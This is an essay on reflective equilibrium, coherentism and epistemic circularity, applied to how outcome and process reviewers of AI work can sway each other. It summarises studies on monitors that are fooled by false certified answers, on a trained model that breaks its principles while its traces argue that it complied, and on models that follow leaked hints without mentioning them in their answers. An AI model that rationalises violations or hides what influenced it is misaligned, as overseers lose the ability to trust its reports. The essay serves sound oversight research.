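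The analogy also fails because the material comes from different sources. In reflective equilibrium, the inquirer brings her own judgments and decides for herself which principles to accept. A reviewer often gets both the answer and its supporting reasoning from one system, which its developers may have trained on how often people approve its work. Rawls excluded judgments from people who stood to gain by them. The same worry arises even if a model wants nothing, because training that rewards approval can shape the reasoning and the answer together.

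A principle, however elegant, affects the equilibrium only if the inquirer finds it convincing. A reviewer who takes the dose from the write-up and then finds that the reasoning fits it has made no judgment of her own against which to test the reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal for addressing a similar problem in ethics. Because philosophers' judgments about cases may already reflect the principles they favour, some philosophers would test principles against the general public's judgments instead. For the dose, this would mean asking a pharmacist for her own estimate before she sees the system's reasoning.

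### The regress of reasons

Philosophers tolerate circular justification because the alternatives also seem bad. Every reason seems to need another reason. We might justify a 40 mg dose by citing a clearance of 2.5 litres an hour, and justify that figure by citing the notes, but someone can still ask why we should trust the notes. Foundationalists hold that such a chain can end in beliefs whose support does not come from other beliefs, such as a technician's belief about a reading she can see. Coherentists hold that only beliefs can justify beliefs, so they need a different solution.

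Letting a chain of justification loop back is the simplest way to avoid a regress, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism points out that such an argument has no force, because the speaker relies on the claim that is in doubt. An example is arguing that the dose must be 40 mg because the clearance is 2.5, and that the clearance must be 2.5 because that makes 40 mg the right dose. Laurence BonJour gave a better answer in 1985. He denied that justification is linear and held that a whole system of beliefs is justified if it is coherent enough, and that a single belief is justified by belonging to such a system.

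But a belief can belong to a very coherent system without adding to its coherence. Suppose a treatment plan has fifty correct steps and one wrong value for drug clearance. A reader who judges the plan as a whole will probably trust that value because the other steps are correct. Coherentists can also require each belief to fit the rest, but this does not help with the dose, because a clearance of 2.5 litres an hour fits the rest of the calculation perfectly.

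According to the isolation objection, coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it doesn't show whether they match the world. The 40 mg write-up would be just as coherent if the patient's clearance were 10 litres an hour, or if there were no patient. The alternative systems objection also applies, because the 80 mg and 160 mg versions are each as coherent as the 40 mg one.

The course handout *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007) explains that reflective equilibrium has its own form of this second problem. Two people who start from different moral judgments may arrive at incompatible principles, each in equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon replies that I should find out where the other person and I diverged and ask which of us was right at that point. I need not accept her principles as justified unless I think her starting points and all her later steps were sound.

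Scanlon's advice works well for reviews. Comparing the 40 mg and 80 mg versions shows that they use the same formula, target and interval, and differ only in clearance. A reviewer who asks for rival versions of an answer can therefore learn which figure most needs checking. She still has to find out which clearance is right, and she can't do that by comparing the versions again.

Most coherentists give input from the world some role in justification. BonJour gave a special role to "cognitively spontaneous beliefs", which occur to a person without inference, as when she glances at a dial. Other coherentists have similar categories. Depending on the details, philosophers often class these theories as weak foundationalism, on which coherence cannot justify beliefs from scratch but can strengthen beliefs that already have a little support. This fits the probability result that agreement between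 two independent reports adds no support if neither report has any evidential value alone.

### Whether the starting judgments are credible

Richard Brandt raised the best-known objection to reflective equilibrium in 1979. He saw no reason to think that people's confidence in their moral judgments tracks how credible those judgments are. If it does not, someone who carefully fits her judgments together may end up with only a coherent fiction. Critics add that a person could be calm, informed and disinterested and still be sure that morality requires killing at random.

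*Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* summarises Daniels's two answers. First, he thought critics were wrong to compare moral judgments with reports of observations. When someone challenges a moral judgment, people usually defend it by giving reasons, and seldom by describing the conditions in which they made it, so in this respect moral judgments are more like theoretical claims. Second, he thought the demand for proof of reliability was premature, because we won't understand what moral facts might be well enough to explain how anyone could detect them until we are closer to a wide equilibrium.

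Both answers are reasonable in ethics, where there is no instrument to consult, but neither helps much with the dose. People can measure a patient's clearance, and everyone involved knows what would make the figure true. A reviewer who accepts 2.5 litres an hour because the rest of the work fits it can't defend that by saying the science is too young. Daniels's answers may work better for work that nobody can measure, such as an AI system's summary of a moral debate, where careful judgments may be most of what a reviewer has.

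Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, take the objection seriously enough to build an answer into the method. They develop a version by the philosopher Catherine Elgin and use the word "commitments" for the claims about the subject that a person accepts. On their account, a position is in reflective equilibrium only if it meets four conditions:

- The commitments, the theory and the background theories agree.
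- The position serves the aims of the inquiry, such as precision or simplicity.
- It respects the commitments that people brought to the inquiry, so that they can explain why they gave up any of them.
- Enough of the final commitments have some credibility that does not come from coherence.

The last condition answers Brandt's objection. Even Goodman seems to have wanted more than a virtuous circle, since he had said in 1952 that coherence can increase credibility but cannot create it.

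Baumberger and Brun distinguish this independent credibility from the credibility a claim has at the start of an inquiry. Suppose the notes give a clearance of 2.5, and the staff later discover that the blood came from another patient. The figure was there from the start and still fits the calculation, but it has lost its independent support. A laboratory result that arrives later can have plenty of independent support, even though nobody had it at the start.

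They also separate commitments that come from evidence from commitments a person holds only because she derived them from the theory she is building. They exclude the derived commitments when judging whether the finished theory is still about the original subject, because these either repeat what went into the theory or are by-products of it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who recalculates 40 mg from the write-up has only derived a consequence of the system's account.

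The condition about respecting earlier commitments also has a practical use. Suppose a pharmacist expects a dose of around 80 mg, then reads the system's write-up and changes her estimate to 40 mg. She may be right to change her mind, but she should be able to explain what was wrong with her first estimate. If her only explanation is that the write-up gives a different figure, she has deferred to the system and no longer provides a second opinion.

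### A version that does not imply coherentism

In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) review the main objections to the method and conclude that a version much like this one can survive them. They call it weakly foundationalist because some commitments in the final position must have independent credibility, but this is never enough to justify them by itself, and coherence has to provide the rest of the justification. They don't say how much independent credibility is required. Settling that needs formal work, which they assume will succeed.

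One objection to reflective equilibrium is "garbage in, garbage out". Many people think that after a run of reds a roulette wheel is more likely to land on black. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued that if such people also adopt a rule that permits this inference, their rule and their judgments agree, so defenders of the method must count the mistake as justified. Beisbart and Brun reply that anyone who has good reason to accept probability theory is under pressure to give up both the judgment and the rule. They add that some starting points may never lead to an equilibrium. This is a good answer when background theory conflicts with the error, but pharmacology does not conflict with a clearance of 2.5, which is ordinary for some patients.

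Beisbart and Brun also worry that someone could reach equilibrium too easily, by picking any theory she liked and changing all her commitments to suit it. A system that settles on 40 mg and then fills in a clearance to match is doing much the same thing. They again propose respect for the input commitments as the safeguard. A person applying the method to her own views can provide that safeguard herself, but in review somebody has to keep the inputs in a record that the system cannot rewrite.

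Part of their reply to Brandt is less helpful to reviewers. They say that normal people are fairly good at telling which of their own commitments deserve some credence, and that anyone who is not a sceptic has to assume something of the sort. I can usually assume this about what I saw at a bedside, but a reviewer has no similar reason to assume it about a figure a system wrote down. She would need a record of how often the system copies such figures correctly.

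Beisbart and Brun also answer the complaint that reflective equilibrium does not reliably lead to truth. They say its purpose is to justify theories that help people understand a subject, and that simplicity or breadth can be worth having in such a theory even if they make it somewhat less accurate. That is a respectable aim for a moral theory, but the patient needs the right dose, so even a completely successful defence gives a reviewer little reason to treat a good fit as a sign of a correct answer. Baumberger and Brun say that understanding takes more than equilibrium, since the theory must also meet some standard of rightness outside the equilibrium.

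### Clues and entries

Susan Haack's "foundherentism" is a compromise between foundationalism and coherentism, which she illustrates with a crossword. An entry is supported by its clue and by the other entries that cross it. In *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence*, Haack (2001) compares the clues to experience and the entries to beliefs. The crossing entries give the mutual support that coherentists value. But according to the University of Southampton's *Justification*, a solver can't fill the grid with any words that fit, because the words must also answer the clues.

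Unlike entries, clues do not need justification. A technician's belief about the clearance might be wrong, so it makes sense to ask what supports it. But her seeing the number on the instrument is an event, and events are neither justified nor unjustified. Haack thinks this stops the regress and connects the web of beliefs to the world. She does not think experience settles everything, since a trained observer can still misread what is in front of them.

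Haack rates the evidence for a claim on three things: how strongly it supports the claim, how secure it is independently of the claim, and how much of the relevant evidence it includes. The figures in the 40 mg write-up fully support the dose, which follows from them by arithmetic. Their independent security depends entirely on where the 2.5 came from, and they have none if the system worked backwards from the dose. The write-up also leaves out the most relevant evidence, the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood. Both the process reviewer and the outcome reviewer examined only how strongly the figures support the dose.

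A crossword solver cannot change the clues. In a write-up, a line such as "clearance from the notes: 2.5 litres an hour" is an entry, even though it looks like a clue, because the system wrote it. To see the clue, the reviewer has to open the notes, or better still the laboratory record. Haack similarly argues that scientists who rely on one another's observations need grounds for confidence in the observer's competence and honesty, and in the instruments.

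A good crossword also has only one solution, so a completed grid is convincing evidence that its answers are right. So many words cross that a wrong one usually conflicts with another. The dose calculation has only one equation, and every possible clearance has a dose that fits it. Fit would be stronger evidence if the record included several separately measured quantities, such as kidney markers, urine output and blood concentrations taken on different days. A false clearance would then have to agree with figures that the system did not choose.

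### Two applications to AI

Brophy applies wide reflective equilibrium to alignment training, in which developers try to make a model's behaviour match human values. His main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Brophy argues that such training resembles reflective equilibrium more than deduction from fixed moral axioms, because it starts from messy judgments, filters them, applies organising principles and repeats. In his account, though, revision is mostly one-way, since the principles change the model's answers but a conflict with a considered judgment does not change the principles. He recommends making the principles revisable and checking them against background theories that have independent support.

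Two-way revision is the useful part for review. If a standard keeps passing bad work, reviewers should change the standard, as the pharmacists did when they began to ask for a measured clearance. Brophy's proposal helps less with Brandt's question of whether the judgments are credible to begin with. When a model writes both the answer and the criticism of it, people who revise the principles to match might only make a shared mistake harder to find. Brophy does list the opacity of models among the places where the analogy fails. His paper is a philosophical argument without an experiment, and it is mainly about values, so it doesn't establish how well the method would work for factual answers.

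Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, are closer to the problem of false coherence. They study safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Developers increasingly use AI to produce such documents, and the researchers worry that the results may look coherent when no person properly understands them. They use the term "pathological coherence" for coherence that people achieve by ignoring or suppressing things they should have considered. They suggest asking whether:

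- the case leaves out awkward facts;
- it admits doubts in one place and neutralises them in the overall conclusion;
- its writers took other explanations seriously;
- it hangs together only because they drew the boundary of the system too narrowly;
- they smoothed away the views of dissenting experts;
- it absorbs anomalies too easily.

The question about boundaries would help with the 40 mg dose, because the write-up is coherent only as long as it leaves out the source of the clearance. The other questions might reveal very little, because if the system misread a line in the notes, nobody suppressed a doubt or silenced an expert. A system could also learn to write documents that do well on the list by including a few modest doubts and a rival explanation that it duly considers and rejects.

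The same researchers separately require what they call "tethering", which is probably more useful here. The writers of a safety case must tie its claims to evidence, and state where that evidence came from and why it is trustworthy. This catches honest misreadings as well as deliberate ones, as long as somebody traces the evidence back to a source that the system did not write.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its products. They report that looking for weaknesses of this kind led them to change both the system's design and the argument for its safety. They did not measure how often the questions catch a bad case, and they have not yet run the tests they devised for decision-makers. In one of those tests, people must handle an automated output that is plausible but logically flawed. A hospital could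 adapt this by mixing the 40 mg write-up in with sound ones and counting how many pharmacists ask where the clearance came from, with and without the list in front of them.

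## How the answer sways the review of reasoning, and the reasoning the review of the answer

Researchers have tested AI reviewers by mixing flawed work with sound work and varying what the reviewers see. In these tests, reviewers who believed an answer was right tended to find fewer errors in its reasoning, and some reviewers who read the reasoning accepted wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. When both effects occur in one review process, each reviewer's approval can contribute to the other's.

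### Physics solutions with a certified answer

The most detailed evidence on how an answer affects process review comes from physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write step-numbered solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Any errors were the models' own. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

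Eight monitors, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Fable 5, had to decide whether each solution contained a false step and to name the first one. They worked under several conditions:

- **Blind:** the monitor sees the problem and the solution, but no reference answer.
- **Hint:** it also sees the reference answer, with a note that nobody has verified it.
- **Certified:** it sees the reference answer with a note that it is known to be correct, and a warning that a correct answer doesn't make the reasoning sound.
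- **Revise:** it gives a blind verdict, then sees the certified answer and may change its verdict.
- **Reconsider:** it gives a blind verdict and may then change it, but never sees the reference answer.

The blind condition measures how well a monitor checks reasoning without outside help. The monitor can read the solution's final answer but doesn't know whether it is right. In the revise condition, the same monitor reviews the same solution again after learning the right answer. Models often change a verdict simply because someone asks them to look again. The reconsider condition measures how often that happens, and subtracting those changes leaves the effect of learning the right answer.

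The certified answer seemed to make the monitors much better at reviewing reasoning. Their mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 when blind to 0.712 with the hint and 0.796 with the certificate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed.

Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that monitors flagged rose from roughly 0.65 to 0.95. For the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, the share fell from about 0.52 to 0.44. The 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of 0.196 to a rise of 0.030, so the certificate may have made monitors worse at flagging these solutions or made no difference, but there is no evidence that it helped.

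A monitor can catch a wrong answer by comparing it with the reference, without reading any of the steps. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that this check alone would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.888, above the monitors' average, while missing all 24 other flawed solutions. The comparison also made weak monitors look strong. With the certificate, Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of the wrong-answer solutions and Fable 5 flagged 99%, although their blind balanced accuracies were 0.528 and 0.844.

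Locating an error is harder than noticing that there is one. Monitors identified the exact first false step in 26% of flawed solutions when blind and in 38% with the certificate. With the certificate, they missed fewer flawed solutions but more often placed the error too late (35% of cases, compared with 21% when blind). Late placement would be expected if monitors worked backwards from a result known to be wrong, but the experiment can't confirm that they did.

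### Changing the certificate and nothing else

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so the researchers next kept each solution fixed and changed only the certificate. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each solution's answer was correct. The monitors flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they saw the true certificate, and 38.9 points fewer than when they saw no certificate.

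The monitors even passed solutions with errors they were able to find. In 177 cases, a monitor reviewing blind had identified the exact first false step. Monitors passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true certificate, but 98 when given the false one.

The reverse change had a similar effect. When monitors reviewed 50 sound solutions alongside a wrong answer that the researchers presented as certified, flagging rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the error in a step of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion, although those steps were correct as far as the labels show. A monitor that had only detected the mismatch could have flagged the final line instead.

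More capable monitors were no safer: Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the wrong-answer solutions when blind but 27% when shown the false certificate, and Fable 5 fell from 83% to 19%. False certificates can also arise without a malicious colleague. The researchers closely examined 99 benchmark answers and judged 16 of them to be wrong or physically defective.

Some of this deference is reasonable. Of all 237 solutions, 45% contain a false step, but only 16% of the 154 with right answers do. A monitor should therefore rate a false step as less likely when it is told that the answer is right. But if someone then treats the monitor's pass as a separate check on the reasoning and adds it to the evidence that the answer is right, they count the answer twice. Norman Daniels's independence constraint rules out this kind of double counting.

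### How far to trust the labels

These results depend on knowing which solutions were flawed, which is hard to establish in physics at this level. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. On the solutions they both covered, the physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether there was any error. Where both named a first false step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

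The 24 solutions with right answers and false steps are the weakest part of the data. The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of them. The people and models who set the labels also knew the reference answer. This could have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that matched it, which is the same effect under study.

Most of the errors in this group were also harmless. Eight were in passages that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that left the result unchanged. Only two solutions had a broken argument for the right answer. One answered a question partly about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model's argument was that the frequency falls because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does fall, because the mute adds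 mass. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often monitors miss a lucky answer.

The false-certificate result is more secure because it compares verdicts on identical text and depends mainly on whether the final answers were right, which the labels record reliably. The result for sound solutions also depends on the labelers not having missed errors in them. No model wrote these solutions to fool a monitor, so the figures don't show how the monitors would handle sabotage.

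Other researchers have found that the reasoning behind right answers is hard to review, at least when judging which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step influenced the answer and found that readers of the text could identify the influential steps fairly well in incorrect responses, but hardly at all in correct ones.

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started from 450 mathematics solutions in which human labelers had approved every step. They replaced one middle step in each with a plausible but illogical one and left the later steps unchanged. Three judge models reported an error in 88–94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40–55% of the originals. They identified the replaced step in only 56–68% of the altered solutions. A reviewer this unsure about the steps has a strong incentive to rely on the answer whenever one is available.

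*BiasScope* (2026), a catalogue of flaws in AI judges, uses "fallacy-oversight bias" for this tendency to judge by the conclusion and miss fallacies in the reasoning. The trade-off also extends beyond physics. According to *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), giving judges extra material, such as reference answers, raises their overall accuracy but makes them prone to new biases.

### Outcome bias in people

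Knowing the outcome also sways human reviewers. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

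Afterwards, the researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still showed the bias. Four students believed they had ignored the outcome, but each had rated the successful decisions higher.

Twenty students is a small sample, but larger studies have found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after success than after failure. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64, with a wide margin of error. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, found average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. Its wording apparently gave the failed operation a 2% risk of death and the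 successful one 8%, which would make the failed decision the better one.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, the good outcome went with the worse reasoning. A student draws a card from one of two decks and wins $20 if it is red. One deck is half red, and nobody knows the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". He draws from the mystery deck first, then switches. Switching is sensible if he lost the first draw but a mistake if he won, because a red card is a reason to stay with the mystery deck.

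Yet when people read that he had won, 13 became more willing to let him choose for them and 1 became less willing. When they read that he had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing.

Baron and Hershey told the students everything the physician knew, so the outcome could add no evidence about the quality of the decision. They accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. In the physics experiment, by contrast, a right answer is real evidence about the derivation, so the students made a clearer mistake than the monitors did. The effect appeared in both groups even though the students rejected the use of outcomes and the monitors had an explicit warning in their instructions.

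### Reading the reasoning before judging the answer

Reasoning can sway outcome reviewers in turn. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small language model towards particular behaviours, such as recommending an immediate payoff over a larger one later, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly argued in its traces that its answers complied with them. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours. Motivated reasoning differs from unfaithfulness, because a trace can accurately record reasoning that was slanted from the start.

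They then used the original version of the same small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, as a monitor. It judged each answer once with only the principles and the answer, and once with the trace as well. The researchers counted the violations that the monitor caught without the trace but approved with it. That number grew as training went on in all five settings.

The comparison is a good one because the answer and the monitor stay the same and only the trace is added. But the model broke its principles more often as training continued, which gave the monitor more violations to get wrong and may explain part of the growth in the count. Howe and Carroll also didn't count the opposite cases, in which the trace helped the monitor catch a violation it would have missed, so the net effect of reading traces is unknown. They ran each experiment once and give no error bars. They also had no equivalent of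 the reconsider condition to show how often this monitor changes its verdict even without the trace.

A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoned before giving its verdict and made this error in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, however long the other model had been trained. Howe and Carroll still worry, because developers usually monitor large models with smaller and cheaper ones. Developers could have the small monitor refer difficult cases to a stronger one, but a small monitor that accepts the trace is unlikely to flag the case as difficult.

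### Newer evidence on stronger judges

Capability helps less than that result suggests, at least for judges that must answer immediately. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers with and without the reasoning traces behind them in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. The table covers factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Its percentages come from dividing the researchers' error counts by the number of correct or wrong answers. The last column divides the pass rate for correct answers by the pass rate for wrong ones, so a ratio of 1 means that a pass is no evidence that an answer is correct.

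| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Correct answers passed: answer only → with trace | Wrong answers passed: answer only → with trace | Ratio: answer only → with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 3.2 → 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% | 5.5 → 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 7.9 → 1.2 |

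Traces from the small Qwen model helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. It passed far fewer wrong answers, and its passes became better evidence that an answer was correct, though it also rejected 44% of the correct answers. With traces from the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1, the same judge passed most of the wrong answers, and a pass from it or from GPT-4o was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. So a judge's performance with one system's traces can be a poor guide to its performance with another's.

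These judges are all old models, and Tu and colleagues didn't let them reason before giving a verdict, so current monitors that reason first may do much better. The type of question also matters, because some traces give the judge little it can check. When a model tries to recall who appeared in a music video, for example, its trace is mostly further recollections, which the judge can't verify.

On 140 competition mathematics problems, half of them answered correctly, seeing the trace lowered the accuracy of five of the six judges, though for two of them by only about two percentage points. This happened even though mathematics should be more favourable to traces, because a judge can check each step.

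Another test by the same researchers suggests that the judges were partly reacting to how smoothly the traces read. They put four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of each trace, including one on how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed. The added facts have no bearing on whether an answer is correct, though it is reasonable to distrust an author who opens with them.

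### What reviewers lose without the trace

Hiding all traces from reviewers would be a mistake, because some problems are visible only in the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. The models followed the hint to a wrong answer in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the trace contained words related to the hint while the answer text shown to the user did not. The reverse happened in 0.5% of cases, and in 11.8% neither text mentioned the hint.

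Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which may appear for other reasons, and didn't test whether a monitor would have noticed them. The rates also ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Still, someone checking whether a model used a leaked answer key will do better with the trace than without it.

A trace is most useful for finding out how the model arrived at its answer. It can also help a reviewer judge whether the answer is right if the reviewer can check its claims, but otherwise it may only make the answer more convincing. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how well monitors detect a model's reliance on hints, comparing models that reason in text with models that reason in internal numerical states. Success depended less on the form of reasoning than on the monitor's access to the model's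 internals and on features of the task, such as whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning that can support it.

Howe and Carroll suggest that traces might be more trustworthy on hard problems, where a model cannot reach the answer without writing out its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since their monitors still failed on traces that the models needed. But those failures involved influences that the traces left out, and nobody has yet shown whether necessary reasoning is less misleading in the way Howe and Carroll describe.

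It makes sense to measure whether traces help a particular monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that successful monitoring depends on, one of which is that reading the trace adds to what a monitor can learn from the model's actions alone. A developer can test this by running the same monitor with and without traces on cases where the truth is known, and counting how many verdicts change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

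### How the loop closes

Suppose an outcome reviewer reads the whole write-up of the 40 mg dose, finds the reasoning convincing and passes the answer. The hospital's software then marks the dose as verified and sends the write-up to a process reviewer, who is now in the same position as the monitors with the false certificate. She might otherwise have questioned the clearance of 2.5 litres an hour, but it looks fine to her because the dose is verified, so she passes the steps. Her pass then goes back to the outcome reviewer, who becomes more confident in the answer. Both reviewers read the work, and neither copied the other's verdict.

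A rough calculation indicates how much evidence can be lost when one review sways the other. In the earlier example, each review passes 90% of sound work and 30% of unsound work. If the reviews are independent and both pass the work, the probability that it is sound rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

Now suppose the second reviewer learns that the work passed the first review, and this makes her flag unsound work 39 percentage points less often, the drop that Yeadon and colleagues measured between blind review and review with a false certificate. She then passes 69% of the unsound work that reaches her. Even if she also passes all the sound work, her pass raises the probability that a piece is sound only to 0.81.

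The real loss may be smaller than calculated, because the physics monitors had a certificate that presented the answer as known to be correct, and a colleague's pass would probably influence a reviewer less. It could also be larger, because the calculation leaves out any effect of the reasoning on the first reviewer. Sending the verdict back for another look adds nothing, since there is no new information about the patient.

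### Recording each verdict before showing the other

The order of the two reviews determines which of these influences can reach the verdicts.

| Order of review | Influence that remains |
|---|---|
| The outcome reviewer decides first, and the process reviewer sees the verdict | The answer sways the review of the reasoning |
| The process reviewer decides first, and the outcome reviewer sees the trace and the verdict | The reasoning sways the review of the answer |
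| Both see everything and discuss it before deciding | Both |
| Each records a verdict before seeing the other's, and the outcome reviewer does not see the trace | Neither, in the recorded verdicts |

The last order keeps the two reviews from justifying each other. The outcome reviewer gets the question, the source material and the answer, and preferably works out an answer before looking at the system's. The process reviewer gets the trace but doesn't learn whether anyone has approved the answer.

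Hiding the answer itself from the process reviewer is harder, because traces usually lead up to it, and may not be worth the effort. When Yeadon and colleagues showed monitors one step at a time and hid the rest, balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614, and monitors found the exact first error in 20% of flawed solutions instead of 26%. But this setup changed several things at once. A monitor that judges every step separately has many more chances to raise a false alarm, so hiding the conclusion may not have caused the decline.

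Once both verdicts are on record, the reviewers can compare them. In the physics experiment, the monitors that gave a blind verdict before seeing the certified answer were the best at finding errors. They named the exact first false step in 42% of flawed solutions, compared with 38% for monitors that had the certified answer from the start. Their balanced accuracy was 0.783, only slightly lower than that of the other group. Committing to a verdict first therefore did little harm to accuracy and may have helped the monitors find errors.

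Some of the revised verdicts were worse, though. Learning the right answer increased the rate at which monitors withdrew flags by 41 percentage points for sound solutions, where the flag was wrong, and by 19 points for solutions with a right answer but a false step, where the flag was correct. Both figures are after subtracting the changes monitors made when merely asked to reconsider. Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly good at telling the two kinds of solution apart, while Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B withdrew flags about equally often for both.

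For this reason, a second verdict should not overwrite the first. A reviewer who withdraws a flag should be able to say what was wrong with it. If the two reviewers change their verdicts after talking, it makes sense to count the result as one joint review and to treat the verdicts they recorded beforehand as the evidence of two separate reviews.

Retaining the monitors' first verdicts would keep every violation in Howe and Carroll's count flagged, because the count includes only violations the monitor had caught from the answer alone. It would probably also preserve many of the 98 correct diagnoses that the physics monitors abandoned, although nobody tested the effect of showing a monitor a false certificate after it has given a verdict.

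The drawback is more false alarms. If either reviewer's first flag sends work for further checks, then with the pass rates above, 19% of sound work will need a second look. That is probably acceptable for drug doses. For routine work, a team might use the full procedure only on a random sample.

As with the two pharmacists in separate rooms, recording verdicts separately still doesn't correct a false input that both reviewers take from the write-up.

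## Estimating one review's reliability from the other

The calculations so far used assumed rates at which each review passes sound and unsound work. Measuring these rates requires cases with known answers, which are scarce for the work people most want AI systems to do. Without them, a developer may well use the other review's verdicts instead, and call a process reviewer 95% accurate when it has only been shown to match an outcome reviewer 95% of the time.

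### How each review comes to grade the other

Human labels on individual steps are expensive, so developers often train process reviewers from final answers. In Math-Shepherd (2023), a model continues a solution several times from a given step, and the developers score the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. In the dosing example, one step puts the clearance at 2.5 litres an hour when it is really 5. Eight continuations from that step will probably all reach 40 mg. The answer key has 80 mg, so the step scores 0 out of 8 and the process reviewer learns to flag it. But if the labels come from an outcome reviewer who recalculates the dose from the write-up, the step scores 8 out of 8.

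An estimate of an outcome reviewer's reliability can also depend on process review. Without an answer key, people may read the reasoning behind a sample of answers and judge whether the reviewer's verdicts seem right. If the reasoning behind a wrong answer looks sound, they will count the reviewer's pass as correct.

Suppose two reviewers judge 1,000 write-ups. Both are good at catching slips in arithmetic, but neither looks up where the inputs came from.

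| Write-ups | Both pass | Only the process reviewer flags | Only the outcome reviewer flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 sound | 672 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 200 with an arithmetic slip | 0 | 11 | 11 | 178 |
| 100 with a misread input | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 772 | 25 | 25 | 178 |

The two reviewers agree on 950 of 1,000 write-ups, so each appears 95% accurate if the other's verdicts are treated as correct. Each is actually 87.5% accurate, and both miss every misread input. Of the 772 write-ups that pass both reviews, 13% are unsound.

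If the process reviewer starts tracing inputs to their source and catches all 100 misread ones, its true accuracy rises to 97.5% but its agreement with the outcome reviewer falls to 85%, so a developer who selects reviewers by agreement would reject the improvement. Agreement can also rise as the work under review gets worse. With 400 misread inputs, only 400 sound write-ups, and the same error rates in each row, agreement rises to 96% while true accuracy drops to 58%.

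*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) studied search systems from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, using Umbrela, a language-model tool that labels how relevant a document is to a query. Umbrela was used to reorder the documents each system had found, and human assessors confirmed that this improved the results. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, compared with between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs of reordered systems, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Umbrela's scores therefore became misleading once it had helped to build the systems it was scoring.

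### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning epistemic circularity, which means defending a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gives the classic account. Suppose someone looks out of a window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. I can check by looking too, but then I rely on sense perception to show that sense perception is reliable. Taking a photograph doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at it.

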